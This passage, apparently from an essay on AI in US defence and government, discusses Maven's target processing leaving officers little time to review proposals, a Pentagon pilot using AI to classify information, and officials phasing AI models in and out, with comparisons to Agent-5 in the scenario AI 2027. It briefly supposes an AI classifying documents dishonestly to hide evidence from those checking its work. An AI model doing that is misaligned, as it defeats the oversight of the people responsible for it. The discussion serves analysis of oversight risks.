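With 50 officers, each target would get just under five minutes. Actual staffing may be higher, and the US may not need to process targets at Maven's full capacity. In the 2026 war with Iran, it struck about 340 targets a day on average over the first 38 days, far fewer than Maven could process. But an officer with a minute per target would have to accept most of what the system proposed. Legally, the officer would still make the decision, just as Agent-5 in *AI 2027* still needs permission for major decisions in mid-2028.

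In office work, too, it can be hard to tell whether an AI is advising or deciding. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a trial in which AI will help manage the classification of military information. Classification determines who may read a document, so an AI that classified documents badly or dishonestly could keep evidence from the people best placed to check its other work.

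How fast a government can stop using an AI also matters. Platformer reports that in spring 2026, one group of American officials was phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while another was giving agencies more access to them. In *AI 2027*, senior officials take about six months to go from their first conversations with Agent-5 to accepting nearly all its recommendations.
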